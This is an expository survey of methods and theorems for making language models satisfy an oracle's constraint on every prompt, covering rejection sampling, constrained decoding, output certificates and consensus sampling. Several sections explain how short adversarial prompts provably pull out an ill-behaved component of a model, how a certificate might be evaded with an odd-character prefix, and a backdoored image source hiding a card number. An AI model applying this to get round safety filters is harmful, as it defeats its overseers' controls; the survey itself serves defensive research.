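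Khalifa and colleagues tried the filtering approach on the same word in 2020. They sampled a million texts from the smallest GPT-2 model and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They fine-tuned the model on all but 500 of these, which they used for validation. When validation loss was lowest, only about 56% of the model's new texts contained the word. Higher rates tended to come with rising validation loss, a sign that the model was memorising its training texts. The experiment tested one word on one very old model, so the 56% figure is weak evidence about current systems. But it shows that a model can fall far short of the threshold even when every training example satisfies the constraint.

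A footnote in the paper describes a hypothetical oracle that is much harder to learn. It computes a hash of the text (a scrambled number with no visible relation to the content) and rejects about half of all texts. q\* would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, closer than for almost any keyword, but a model would have practically no pattern to learn. A small divergence therefore doesn't mean that a constraint is easy to train.

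### What the impossibility theorem rules out

If a program is allowed to set token probabilities to zero, the softmax argument no longer applies, and some model might reproduce q\* exactly, as happens in some special cases. If the original model is an n-gram model, which predicts each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, known algorithms can build the exact q\* for a banned or required word. If it is a neural model, q\* can be reproduced exactly when the constraint only fixes how the output begins.

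Kim and colleagues prove that no method works in general if P ≠ NP. This is the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems have no fast solution method even though a proposed solution can be checked quickly. "Fast" means that computing time grows at most polynomially with the length of the text. Their Theorem 1 is that, if P ≠ NP, there are a fast language model p and a fast 0-or-1 oracle C for which no fast autoregressive model has exactly the distribution q\*.

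The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true.

1. The original model writes a 3SAT problem, a separator and a proposed solution. Every well-formed combination has positive probability, including those with wrong solutions.
2. The oracle checks the format and the solution. Take the problem "x1 or not x2 or x3; not x1 or not x3". The values true, true, false pass, while false, true, false fail the first clause. This check is fast.
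3. Under q\*, only problems with a correct solution have positive probability, so an unsolvable problem can never appear.
4. Suppose a fast model had the same possible outputs as q\*. Anyone could feed it a problem and multiply its next-token probabilities along the way. The product would be positive if the problem had a solution and zero if it did not. This would decide 3SAT quickly, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

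The paper's formal definition of an autoregressive model applies a softmax to real-valued scores, so the model gives every token a nonzero probability. It therefore can't match q\* even for the ban on "bad", and proving this requires no conjecture about P and NP. The theorem becomes informative when masking is allowed, because its proof relies only on the model being fast.

The theorem rules out only an exact match to q\*, and only for a model and oracle built for the purpose. A program that always wrote the same solvable problem with its correct solution would satisfy the 3SAT oracle perfectly, though it would be far from q\*. The theorem also doesn't rule out models that come very close to q\*, and its proof doesn't carry over directly to δ below 1, where q\* has no new zeros. Kim and colleagues offer no proof for the ban on "bad", but they say that they know of no technique for matching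 q\* and doubt that one exists.

### Training a proposal and rejecting its failures

GUARD addresses this limit by combining training with rejection sampling. Training produces a proposal model m that usually satisfies the constraint and stays close to q\*. At run time, GUARD samples outputs from m and returns the first one that passes the oracle, so every returned output satisfies the constraint even if m is imperfect.

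If m is the original model, the returned outputs follow q\* exactly, because rejection leaves the proportions among passing outputs unchanged. However, the sampler needs 1/A draws on average, where the acceptance rate A is the probability that an output of m passes. A trained proposal needs fewer draws, but its passing outputs may no longer have the right proportions.

Theorem 2 relates the two effects. Let m₊ be the distribution of the returned outputs. For any passing output y,

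m₊(y) = m(y) / A, and so ln( q\*(y) / m(y) ) = ln( q\*(y) / m₊(y) ) − ln A.

Since q\* produces only passing outputs, averaging both sides over q\* gives

D(q\*‖m) = D(q\*‖m₊) − ln A.

The first term on the right is the distortion of the returned outputs, and −ln A is the natural log of the average number of draws per returned output. Neither can be negative, so a small D(q\*‖m) keeps both small. For example, if D(q\*‖m) is 1 nat, the distortion is at most 1 nat and the sampler needs at most e ≈ 2.72 draws on average.

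This training objective also avoids the problem from the previous section, that D(p‖q\*) is infinite at δ = 1. It uses the divergence in the other direction, D(q\*‖m), and the softmax ensures that m gives every output of q\* some probability.

Kim and colleagues compare three ways to obtain m. The simplest is a prompt that asks for the required property. The second is fine-tuning on samples of the original model that pass, as Khalifa and colleagues did. The third, Distributional Policy Gradient (DPG), draws samples from m itself while training it. Only passing outputs change m. Each becomes more likely, with a weight proportional to p(y)/m(y), which corrects for sampling from m instead of q\*. As m improves, more samples pass and training speeds up. DPG works with a black-box oracle because it needs only the oracle's scores. They recommend starting DPG by fine-tuning on passing outputs from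 the prompted model, because almost nothing from the original model passes.

### The two experiments

The first experiment again required the word "amazing" in 30-token texts from Gemma-2B. The original model included it with probability 0.0023. After training with a budget of 800,000 draws, GUARD's acceptance rate was 0.416. With Theorem 2, we can compare GUARD with two samplers described above.

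| Sampler | Average draws per output | Distortion, in nats | Rejection cost, in nats | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with rejection | 435 | 0 | 6.07 | 6.07 |
| "Amazing" forced in at the end | 1 | 6.06 | 0 | 6.06 |
| GUARD | 2.4 | 0.633 | 0.88 | 1.51 |

The first two samplers have nearly the same sum, but one uses more computation and the other causes more distortion. GUARD reduces both. Counting only draws, it makes up for its training after about 1,850 outputs, since each output saves more than 430 draws. Fine-tuning on filtered samples did worse on the same budget, which is unsurprising because 800,000 draws from the original model yield only about 1,840 passing texts.

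Prompting gave a high acceptance rate without any training, but it also caused a large distortion. The prompted model tended to place "amazing" near the start and wrote texts that were more alike. Kim and colleagues measured the average similarity between pairs of texts at 0.365 for q\*, 0.372 for GUARD and 0.488 for prompting. The oracle can't detect this loss of variety, because every returned text contains the word.

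In the second experiment, which used prompts, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories had to continue a sad two-sentence opening so that an emotion classifier gave the last sentence a "joy" probability above 0.98. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306, which reduces the average number of draws per accepted output from 200 to about 3.3. The paper plots the distortion without giving a number, but the similarity scores follow the same pattern as before: 0.876 for q\*, 0.868 for GUARD and 0.956 for prompting.

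These results support the theory on two narrow tasks with small models. The story task used only five openings, so it provides little evidence about how the acceptance rate varies across prompts. The distortion estimates are also based on the few samples of q\* that passed filtering, about 2,300 for the keyword task and 5,000 for the story task.

More computation at run time can reduce the remaining distortion. Quasi-rejection sampling also rejects passing outputs that m produces too often compared with q\*. In a test on the keyword task, it halved a rough measure of the distortion with 1.36 times GUARD's computation, but cutting the measure to a tenth took almost ten times as much. A Markov chain method, which moves step by step from one passing output to another, needed 10 and 50 times the computation for the same two reductions.

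### How a partial threshold supports a full one

Partial thresholds are also useful for rejection sampling. If a model meets δ = 0.9 on every prompt, it needs at most 1.11 draws on average to produce a passing output for any prompt. The probability that ten independent draws all fail is at most 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. A constraint on the average across prompts doesn't guarantee this, because the model could still have a satisfaction rate of zero on a single prompt, and the sampler would then run forever.

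If training reached q\* for δ = 0.9 exactly, rejecting the outputs that fail the constraint would turn it into q\* for δ = 1, because both distributions keep the original proportions among passing outputs. Training could therefore use a finite target, with rejection applied during sampling to reach δ = 1.

The number of draws grows quickly as the satisfaction rate falls.

| R(x) | Average draws | Chance that ten draws all fail |
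|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99% |

When R(x) is near zero, a practical system has to stop after a set number of draws and return a fallback answer. The system meets the full threshold only if this fallback passes the oracle for that prompt. For toxicity, a polite refusal usually passes, and for a keyword constraint, the list of required words passes. For other oracles, the developer may not know any passing answer. Even a valid fallback can make the system useless on prompts where it appears often.

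The guarantee applies only to the whole system of model, oracle and sampling loop. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the loop, and it then violates the constraint as often as it did before the loop was added. The oracle must also score every reply before the user sees it, so the system can't display text as the model writes it. Errors in the oracle's scores weaken the guarantee.

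### Constraints written as rules

When someone can write the constraint as a formal rule, a program can enforce it during generation instead of rejecting outputs that break it. The program usually applies a mask that blocks every token after which no valid output is possible. For example, if a text in JSON, a common data format, must begin with a brace or a bracket, the mask blocks everything else at the first step. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that such masking is widespread in commercial services, including OpenAI's.

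They also identify a gap in its guarantee. A model may keep opening braces, each of them allowed, until it reaches the length limit with none closed. Their method closes the gap for constraints written as finite automata. An automaton has a finite set of states and rules for which token leads from one state to another, and it accepts a text that ends in an approved state. The method works backwards from the approved states to find the states that can reach a valid ending in exactly the number of tokens left. It then blocks every token that leads anywhere else, so each finished output satisfies the constraint within the limit.

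Masking guarantees validity but not closeness to q\*. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) distinguishes the distribution produced by masking and rescaling at each step from the original model's distribution conditioned on the whole text being valid. In the notation of the previous section, q\* at δ = 1 multiplies each token's probability by R(x, h, t), the chance that the continuation will pass. A mask multiplies it by 1 if that chance is positive and by 0 if it is zero. Knowing where R(x, h, t) is zero is therefore enough to satisfy the constraint, but matching q\* requires its value.

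*GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation generally impractical and instead trains the model with reinforcement learning while the mask is in place. Dang and colleagues approximate the language model with a simpler statistical model that makes the calculation feasible. They then generate many partial texts in parallel and repeatedly reweight them, so that the resulting distribution approaches q\* as the number of texts grows.

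A black-box oracle doesn't reveal even where R(x, h, t) is zero. It scores only finished texts, so proving that a prefix has no passing completion would require querying the oracle on every possible completion. With 20 tokens left and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ completions. An auxiliary model can estimate R(x, h, t), but blocking tokens based on those estimates provides no guarantee. Access to the oracle's code would not always help either. The code of the oracle in the proof of Theorem 1 is fully known, but deciding whether a given problem can still lead to a passing output requires solving 3SAT.

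Automata also make guarantees possible for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Masking each position separately can produce invalid output in these models. If both "1." and ".1" are valid numbers, for example, independent choices can produce "..". In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) sample all positions jointly so that the result satisfies the automaton at every step. On a benchmark of function calls, this raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, from 22.3% to 69.0% under random sampling. The remaining errors show that output in a valid format can still have the wrong content. The method samples correctly at each step but does not reproduce q\* for the model as a whole, and Dang and Ermon call inference over general constraints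 intractable.

These methods can be used with a black-box oracle by learning the rule from its answers. In *Learning and Enforcing Context-Sensitive Control for LLMs*, Albinhassan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2026) start from a simple grammar, sample texts that follow it and have an oracle label them. A logic program then finds additional rules that explain all the labels, and the decoder enforces those rules without consulting the oracle again. In one test, a valid text had to contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. With the learned rules, a Llama model with one billion parameters went from 20% valid texts to 100%, outperforming much larger models that didn't use them.

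The decoder guarantees only that outputs follow the learned grammar. Albinhassan and colleagues confirmed by hand that this grammar matched the true one, which they already had for their small test language. They acknowledge that sampling may not uncover every rule in a larger domain. For a toxicity classifier, the manual check isn't possible because nobody has a true grammar to compare with.

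## Whether a threshold can hold on every possible prompt

A system that queries the oracle before it releases each output can meet δ = 1 on every prompt if its fallback answer passes. Without that check, someone has to show that the model's own outputs meet the threshold on every prompt, and there are too many prompts to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ prompts a second since the universe began would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

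Showing that the threshold holds on every prompt requires a proof. Tests on sampled prompts support conclusions only about the distribution the samples come from. In adversarial testing, people or programs search for a prompt on which the model's expected score falls below the threshold. A single such prompt refutes the claim, but an unsuccessful search doesn't show that none exists.

### A theorem about prompts that bring out bad behaviour

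In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, there is always a prompt on which the model misses the threshold, and that this prompt can be short. They score sentences from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's expected behaviour score on a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes. Adding 1 and halving converts this to a score between 0 and 1, so a threshold of δ = 0.9 corresponds to a behaviour score of 0.8.

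They describe the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved source of text:

p = w · p_bad + (1 − w) · p_good.

The mixture applies to whole texts, including the prompt. With probability w the entire text comes from the ill-behaved source, and otherwise all of it comes from the well-behaved one. The prompt is the beginning of the text, so it is evidence about which source is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved source after prompt x are

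w / (1 − w) · p_bad(x) / p_good(x).

An attacker therefore needs a prompt that the ill-behaved source is far more likely to generate than the well-behaved one. To guarantee that such prompts exist, Wolf and colleagues assume that the two sources are distinguishable. This means that the KL divergence between their next-sentence distributions, averaged over preceding text sampled from the ill-behaved source, is more than some d > 0, however many sentences came before. They also assume that the ill-behaved source has an expected score of at most c after every prompt.

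Under these assumptions, each sampled sentence adds more than d, on average, to the logarithm of p_bad(x) / p_good(x). Some prompt of n sentences must do at least as well as the average, so its ratio is greater than e^(dn). Converted to scores between 0 and 1, the theorem states that some prompt of about

n = ln( 2 / (w · ε) ) / d

sentences brings the model's expected score below c + ε. The model therefore fails every threshold above c on some prompt.

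Suppose the ill-behaved source always violates the oracle, the other source never does, w is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt adds 5 to the logarithm.

| Sentences in the prompt | Probability of the ill-behaved source | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.999999 |
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.99985 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.978 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.234 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

The model meets the threshold δ = 0.99 after one sentence but not after two. If training made w another million times smaller, the prompt needed to push the model below the threshold would grow by fewer than three sentences, because its length depends on the logarithm of w.

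The paper also covers common defences. A developer can put a fixed text before every prompt to encourage good behaviour, but an attacker can overcome it with a prompt whose length grows roughly in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more. The paper suggests that limiting prompt length could in principle protect a model. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the length needed, so shorter prompts may also make the model fail.

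### Whether real models fit the assumptions

The theorem depends on one fixed component, with fixed weight w, staying bad after every prompt. A mixture alone isn't enough, since any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others. A positive probability of bad output isn't enough either. Suppose a model makes each sentence an insult with probability 1%, whatever came before. No prompt lowers its satisfaction rate for the next sentence below 0.99. A source that writes only insults can't be part of this model with a weight of one in a million, because the model would then write four insults in a row with at least that probability, and the actual probability is only one in 100 million. A long enough run of insults rules out any fixed positive weight in the same way.

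The paper's abstract extends the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, which is therefore a broader claim than the theorem supports. The theorem can't rule out models that meet a threshold δ on every prompt. It only implies that they have no component that satisfies its assumptions with c below δ. Applying the theorem to a particular model requires showing that the model contains such a component.

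Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model released in 2023. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to display a bad behaviour, such as disagreeableness, and used it as the ill-behaved component. They used the unmodified chat model as the well-behaved one and measured a divergence of at least 20 nats per sentence between the two. In another experiment, they fed the chat model text written by the ill-behaved copy. The two models' distributions converged, and the chat model's behaviour score turned negative after about three sentences. A standard aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

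For the Llama models as a whole, the paper gives plausible ranges of 5 to 20 for d and 18 to 30 for ln(1/w). The ill-behaved source would have a weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Under the formula, a prompt of two to seven sentences would still bring the model's expected score within 0.05 of that source's.

These experiments show that short prompts of this kind worked on one model, but they are weaker evidence that the model is a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved parts. One experiment used the unmodified chat model as the well-behaved source, and the other used it as the whole mixture. It can't be exactly both, because the mixture would then contain no ill-behaved part. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect support for the mixture. Its formula, which treats the model as a Bayesian learner,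 accurately predicted when examples in the prompt would bring back behaviours that training had suppressed.

Surprisingly, the experiments gave an estimate of d about five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the chat model, which had been trained on human preferences. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it out.

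### Steering the model as it generates

The 2023 theorem applies to models whose weights and internal computations stay fixed after training. Wolf, Wies and colleagues followed it with *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024), which studies steering, the practice of adding a chosen vector to a model's internal activations while it generates. They assume that the activations for acceptable and unacceptable answers are linearly separable and that the added vector pushes them apart by some margin. From these assumptions, they prove a lower bound on the expected behaviour score for any given prompt.

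Their bound means that steering multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by at least e^(2s), where s is proportional to the size of the vector. With s = 3, the factor is about 400, so a prompt with a satisfaction rate of 0.5 reaches at least 0.997, but one that starts at 0.001 is only guaranteed to reach 0.29. A large enough vector guarantees any threshold below 1 for any single prompt. However, one vector guarantees a threshold on all prompts only if the original satisfaction rate never falls below some positive level, and the 2023 theorem concerns prompts that push that rate towards zero.

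Stronger steering also damages the model's other abilities. For small steering vectors, the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question drops by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the vector's size, while the behaviour score improves linearly. Moderate steering can therefore be worthwhile, but the very strong steering needed for the worst prompts would make the model much less useful.

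### A bound that no prompt can break

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that covers every prompt. The paper considers a chatbot with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions, that someone tries to use for something else, such as tax fraud. Its method, VALID, uses a capable model L and a small guide model G. The guide was trained only on text from the intended domain and does not receive the user's prompt as input.

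1. L proposes an output y for the prompt x.
2. The system computes L(y | x), the probability that L gives to this output, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same text without the prompt.
3. It returns y if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a cutoff that the developer picks.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then abstains.

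Let M be the resulting system. It can return y only if y passes the comparison, in which case L proposes y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y) in each round. Over T rounds this gives

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including any that an attacker might invent later.

For example, if k = 3 and T = 1, the comparison allows a factor of 8 per token. If the guide gives the tokens of an unwanted 20-token output an average probability of 0.01 (a geometric mean), the bound is (8 · 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²². For a medical answer whose tokens average 0.2, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the answer. The bound is much weaker for short outputs. For two unwanted tokens with probability 0.01 each, it is 0.0064.

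An attacker normally looks for a prompt that makes L very likely to write the unwanted text, but this filter rejects text when L(y | x) is high. To pass the filter, the attacker has to keep the unwanted text improbable. Emde and colleagues use the sentence "The cow drinks milk" as an example. A prompt to repeat the sentence makes it so likely that the filter blocks it, while a vaguer question about which animal drinks milk may get it through, because L is unlikely to produce that wording.

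### What the certificate costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical question answering. For the medical system, L was Llama-3-8B, and the guide was a 184-million-parameter model trained from scratch on about 200,000 medical question–answer pairs. The unwanted texts were answers on other subjects, such as geography. With the cutoff set to reject 10% of good in-domain texts, 95% of the unwanted texts in each setting had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

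A developer will usually start from the bound they need and then check how many good answers they lose. With a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every unwanted text in the test set, the medical system rejected 15% of good answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, the score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. An item counted as correct if L chose the right option and the filter accepted the reference answer, so the score doesn't measure the answers that users would receive.

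Allowing more attempts reduces the number of lost answers, and the bound grows only in proportion to T. Using the guide alone instead of L would avoid the losses, but it performs much worse at the task. A small model is enough for the guide because it only needs to distinguish the domain from everything else.

The guide G(y) doesn't depend on the prompt, which also limits the kind of oracle that the certificate can represent. The certificate suits an oracle that scores the output alone, but C(x, y) may depend on the prompt too. For example, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing tax returns and a bad one to a question about showering, but G(y) is the same for both.

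### From single outputs to the total probability of violation

The expected-score constraint limits the total probability of all violating outputs, but VALID bounds each output separately, so the total can be large even when each bound is small. For example, a system that picks uniformly at random from 10 billion different insults gives each one a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, yet every output is a violation. That many variants can easily exist, since a ten-word insult with 20 choices for each word has about 10 trillion versions. A bound on single outputs is most useful when the danger is one particular text, such as a password.

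This matters in an example from Emde and colleagues, where a service handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one output per year from a set of unwanted responses. They recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹, which would be about right if the set contained a single response. If it contained 10,000, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service could return about 3,000 of them a year.

They do write down the bound on the total, which is the sum of the individual bounds over all violating outputs:

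total probability of violation ≤ T · Σ 2^(kN) · G(y).

Emde and colleagues call finding the largest bound over all unwanted outputs intractable in practice, since the set of such outputs is enormous and hard to describe. They instead take the largest bound among the unwanted texts in a finite dataset. This result covers every prompt but only the outputs in the dataset. An attacker might ask for a string of odd characters followed by the harmful answer, which is a different output with its own bound. Emde and colleagues consider this attack unlikely to produce coherent harmful text, because the guide model was not trained on such content.

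The total becomes much simpler if the cutoff doesn't grow with length. Suppose the system accepts y only if L(y | x) is at most K · G(y), for a fixed number K. Summing over all violating outputs then gives

total probability of violation ≤ T · K · (probability that G itself produces a violating output).

The guide takes no prompt, so the last factor is the same for every prompt. If that factor is one in 100,000, K is 100 and T is 1, the total is at most 0.1% on every prompt. The system then meets δ = 0.999, as long as the oracle accepts its abstention message.

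A fixed K rejects almost all long answers. Emde and colleagues give an example in which L assigns each token of a good answer a probability of 0.1 and the guide assigns it 0.05. The ratio doubles with every token, so it exceeds 100 at the seventh. VALID therefore lets the cutoff grow with length. But a cutoff that doubles with every token reaches about 10³⁰ at 100 tokens. To secure the same 0.1% total for outputs of that length, the guide would have to violate the oracle no more than about once in 10³³ outputs. No realistic amount of sampling could confirm such a low rate.

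### Comparing several models instead

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a useful bound on the total by comparing several full models, each given the prompt. The developer assumes that at least s of the models are safe but doesn't need to know which ones. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, samples an output from it and computes that output's probability under every model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After T rejections, it abstains.

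Under this rule, the probability of returning y in the first round is the average of the s smallest values, which is at most the average over the s safe models. This bound still holds after summing over any set of unsafe outputs, so over T rounds the total probability of an unsafe output is at most T times the safe models' average probability of producing one. For example, suppose two safe models each violate the oracle once in 100,000 outputs on some prompt, and an attacker controls a third model. Over ten rounds, the probability of an unsafe output on that prompt is at most one in 10,000.

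The guarantee holds on every prompt only if enough of the models are already safe on each prompt, though the safe models can differ from one prompt to the next. The method works well against a backdoor planted in a single model, but it doesn't help against a prompt that breaks most of the models at once, and Kalai and colleagues note that such universal attacks exist. VALID avoids this weakness because its guide does not take the prompt as input.

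The algorithm also abstains often unless the safe models give similar probabilities to the same outputs. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, where 1 would mean identical distributions, the algorithm abstains after T rounds with probability at most 0.9 to the power T. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the risk bound by 44. For long texts, the overlap may be exponentially small, even between harmless models.

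In a test on 30 image prompts, one of three sources secretly encoded a credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned any of those images, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the test doesn't show how often the algorithm would abstain with models from different developers.

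### Why the theorem and the certificate are compatible

The 2023 theorem concerns the distribution of a model's own outputs, while VALID controls which outputs reach the user. The kind of prompt the theorem describes makes L much more likely to write the unwanted text but leaves G(y) unchanged, so the ratio rises past the cutoff and the system rejects the text. L may fail badly on that prompt while M mostly abstains.

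Changing how outputs are released does not by itself guarantee the threshold. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest behaviour score. The attacker then needs only ln(n) / d more sentences, or about 1.4 when d = 5 and n = 1,000. Best-of-n must return one of its samples, so when nearly all of them come from the ill-behaved source, even the best is likely to be bad. VALID and consensus sampling can instead return no output.

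### Refusing every prompt

The extreme case is a program that answers every prompt with the same refusal. If the oracle always accepts that refusal, the program meets every threshold, so no theorem can show that every system must fail on some prompt. Kalai and colleagues count abstention as safe by definition, so their algorithm with zero rounds never answers and is perfectly safe. VALID approaches the same behaviour as its cutoff becomes stricter.

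Some systems with limited uses fall between this program and a general assistant. For example, a developer could build a system that gives approved, prewritten answers to 1,000 common questions and refuses all other prompts. This system also meets δ = 1 if the oracle accepts the 1,000 answers and the refusal, and it is somewhat useful, unlike a constant refusal.

If the oracle evaluates only the output, a developer can check with one query whether the constant refusal passes on every prompt. If the result also depends on the prompt, the same refusal may pass in reply to a request for help with a crime but fail in reply to a medical emergency. With only black-box access to such an oracle, a developer can't verify even the constant refusal on all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

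## Experiments in training a model towards the threshold

A developer who cannot check every prompt can train on many of them and hope the improvement carries over to the rest. Meng and colleagues' 2024 method fine-tunes a model on ordinary text with a penalty that pulls it towards an estimate of q\*, the closest distribution that meets the threshold.

### One round of training

Each round has four steps.

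1. The current model writes outputs for a set of training prompts, and the oracle labels every finished output 0 or 1.
2. The auxiliary model learns to predict this label from each prefix of the output.
3. A program puts the predictions into the formula for q\*. At δ = 1, it multiplies each next-token probability by the predicted satisfaction rate after that token and rescales the results.
4. The main model trains on the text with the usual next-token loss plus a penalty for its divergence from q\*, which stays fixed during this step.

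In step 2, every prefix gets the label of its finished output. If ten sampled outputs share a prefix and seven of them pass, the prediction with the lowest loss for that prefix is 0.7. With enough samples, the best prediction approaches the true satisfaction rate R(x, h). Long prefixes almost never repeat, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. For Llama-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, the auxiliary model had the same layer design but 8 layers instead of 32.

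Suppose the main model gives an insult a probability of 0.3 as the next token, and the auxiliary model predicts a satisfaction rate of 0.5 after the insult and 0.95 after anything else. The target probability of the insult is then 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.665), or 0.18. The divergence at this position is 0.039 nats, which the loss multiplies by a coefficient. Meng and colleagues set the coefficient to 5 in two experiments and 10 in the third.

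The loss adds up these divergences along the training texts, whereas the true divergence between two output distributions is an average over the prefixes that the model itself generates. The two agree on average if the current model generated the training texts. If the texts come from an existing corpus, the penalty omits prefixes that the model would generate but the corpus does not contain.

### Repeating the rounds

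The satisfaction rates change as the main model changes, so the method samples new outputs and retrains the auxiliary model in every round. The sequential version samples outputs, trains the auxiliary model and fine-tunes the main model one after another. The parallel version runs all three steps at the same time on the results of the previous round, which is three times as fast if they take about equally long. However, new outputs take one round to reach the auxiliary model and another to reach the fine-tuning step, so the satisfaction rates in the target describe the main model as it was two rounds earlier.

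Each round's target is the satisfying distribution closest to the latest model, not to the original one, so small errors and the influence of the training text can move the model away from the original over several rounds. To counter this, Meng and colleagues add a second penalty, the preserving regularizer. Training still penalizes divergence from q\* on text related to toxicity, but on general text, such as Wikipedia articles, it penalizes divergence from the original model instead.

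### Using existing texts instead of samples

Meng and colleagues also describe a way to train the auxiliary model without sampling. The method takes texts from the training corpus, removes duplicates, and multiplies each text's loss by p(y | x), the probability the current model gives that text. They argue that the expected loss is then the same as with sampling.

This is true only if the corpus is equally likely to contain every possible output, as it would be if it contained all of them. Let c(y) be the chance that the corpus contains the text y. After the weighting, y counts in proportion to c(y) · p(y | x), whereas sampling counts it in proportion to p(y | x). The satisfaction rates can still be correct under a weaker condition, that the corpus covers passing and violating completions of each prefix equally well. A corpus compiled to study hate speech does not meet this condition. If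 a model passes 90% of the time after some prefix, but the corpus is nine times as likely to contain a violating completion as a passing one, the auxiliary model learns a rate of 0.5.

The correct weight is p(y | x) divided by the probability of y under the process that supplied the text. Meng and colleagues used this ratio in 2022, when they sampled from a partly trained guided model because the original model almost never satisfied the oracle. The denominator is unknown for a corpus that people wrote.

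The weights also vary enormously. If the tokens of one 32-token text have an average log-probability 0.5 nats higher than those of another, its weight is e¹⁶, or about nine million, times as large. A few texts would therefore determine almost everything the auxiliary model learns.

Weighting by probability can work when the texts come from the model itself. *DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a successor to the 2022 method, collects distinct outputs of the model and weights them by their rescaled probabilities. On CommonGen, a benchmark in which a model writes a sentence from given words, doing this with four outputs per input raised keyword coverage from 92.7% to 96.7%. The approximation is good if the collected outputs make up most of the model's probability, which is plausible for short, predictable sentences. In long open-ended text, nearly every sample is distinct anyway, so the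 weights give extra influence to likely texts, which sampling already produces more often.

The 2024 results do not test the corpus weighting. According to the appendix, the auxiliary model learned from sampled outputs in the detoxification and classification experiments, and the description of the remaining experiment also mentions sampled data.

### How errors in the auxiliary model affect the output

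The 2022 method leaves the main model's weights alone and uses the auxiliary model at run time, multiplying next-token probabilities by its predictions. This is guided decoding. Meng and colleagues proved two bounds on how far the guided distribution q can be from q\* at the full threshold. Let ρ be a factor above 1 such that every prediction is less than ρ times too high or too low. (They call this ratio δ.) For outputs of L tokens, the general bound is

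D(q\*‖q) < (2L + 2) · ln ρ.

It grows with length because guided decoding rescales the probabilities at every token, and each rescaling can introduce an error of up to a factor of ρ². The first and last predictions together contribute another factor of ρ².

The second bound applies when the auxiliary model is self-consistent, meaning that its prediction for a prefix equals the average of its predictions after each possible next token, weighted by the main model's probabilities. True satisfaction rates always have this property. With this property, no rescaling is needed, the errors at intermediate prefixes cancel, and the bound is 2 · ln ρ for any length.

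A bound on the divergence also bounds the satisfaction rate A, the probability that a guided output passes. By the identity behind GUARD, D(q\*‖q) at δ = 1 is the distortion of the passing outputs plus −ln A. The distortion is never negative, so A is at least e^(−D(q\*‖q)). With predictions accurate to within 1% (ρ = 1.01) and 100 tokens, the general bound allows a divergence of up to 2.01 nats, which guarantees a satisfaction rate of only 0.13. For a self-consistent model, the guaranteed rate is 0.98.

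The general bound is much too pessimistic for small errors. Rescaling cancels any error that all next tokens share, so only differences between their errors matter. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, limits each token's contribution to (ln ρ)²/2 and the total to L · (ln ρ)²/2. The table shows the satisfaction rate that each bound guarantees for 100 tokens.

| Error ratio ρ | General bound | Sharper general bound | Self-consistent model |
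|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 4 in a billion | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | practically 0 | 0.0003 | 0.44 |

At 1% error, length is hardly a problem even without self-consistency. At 50% error it is, and self-consistency helps a great deal.

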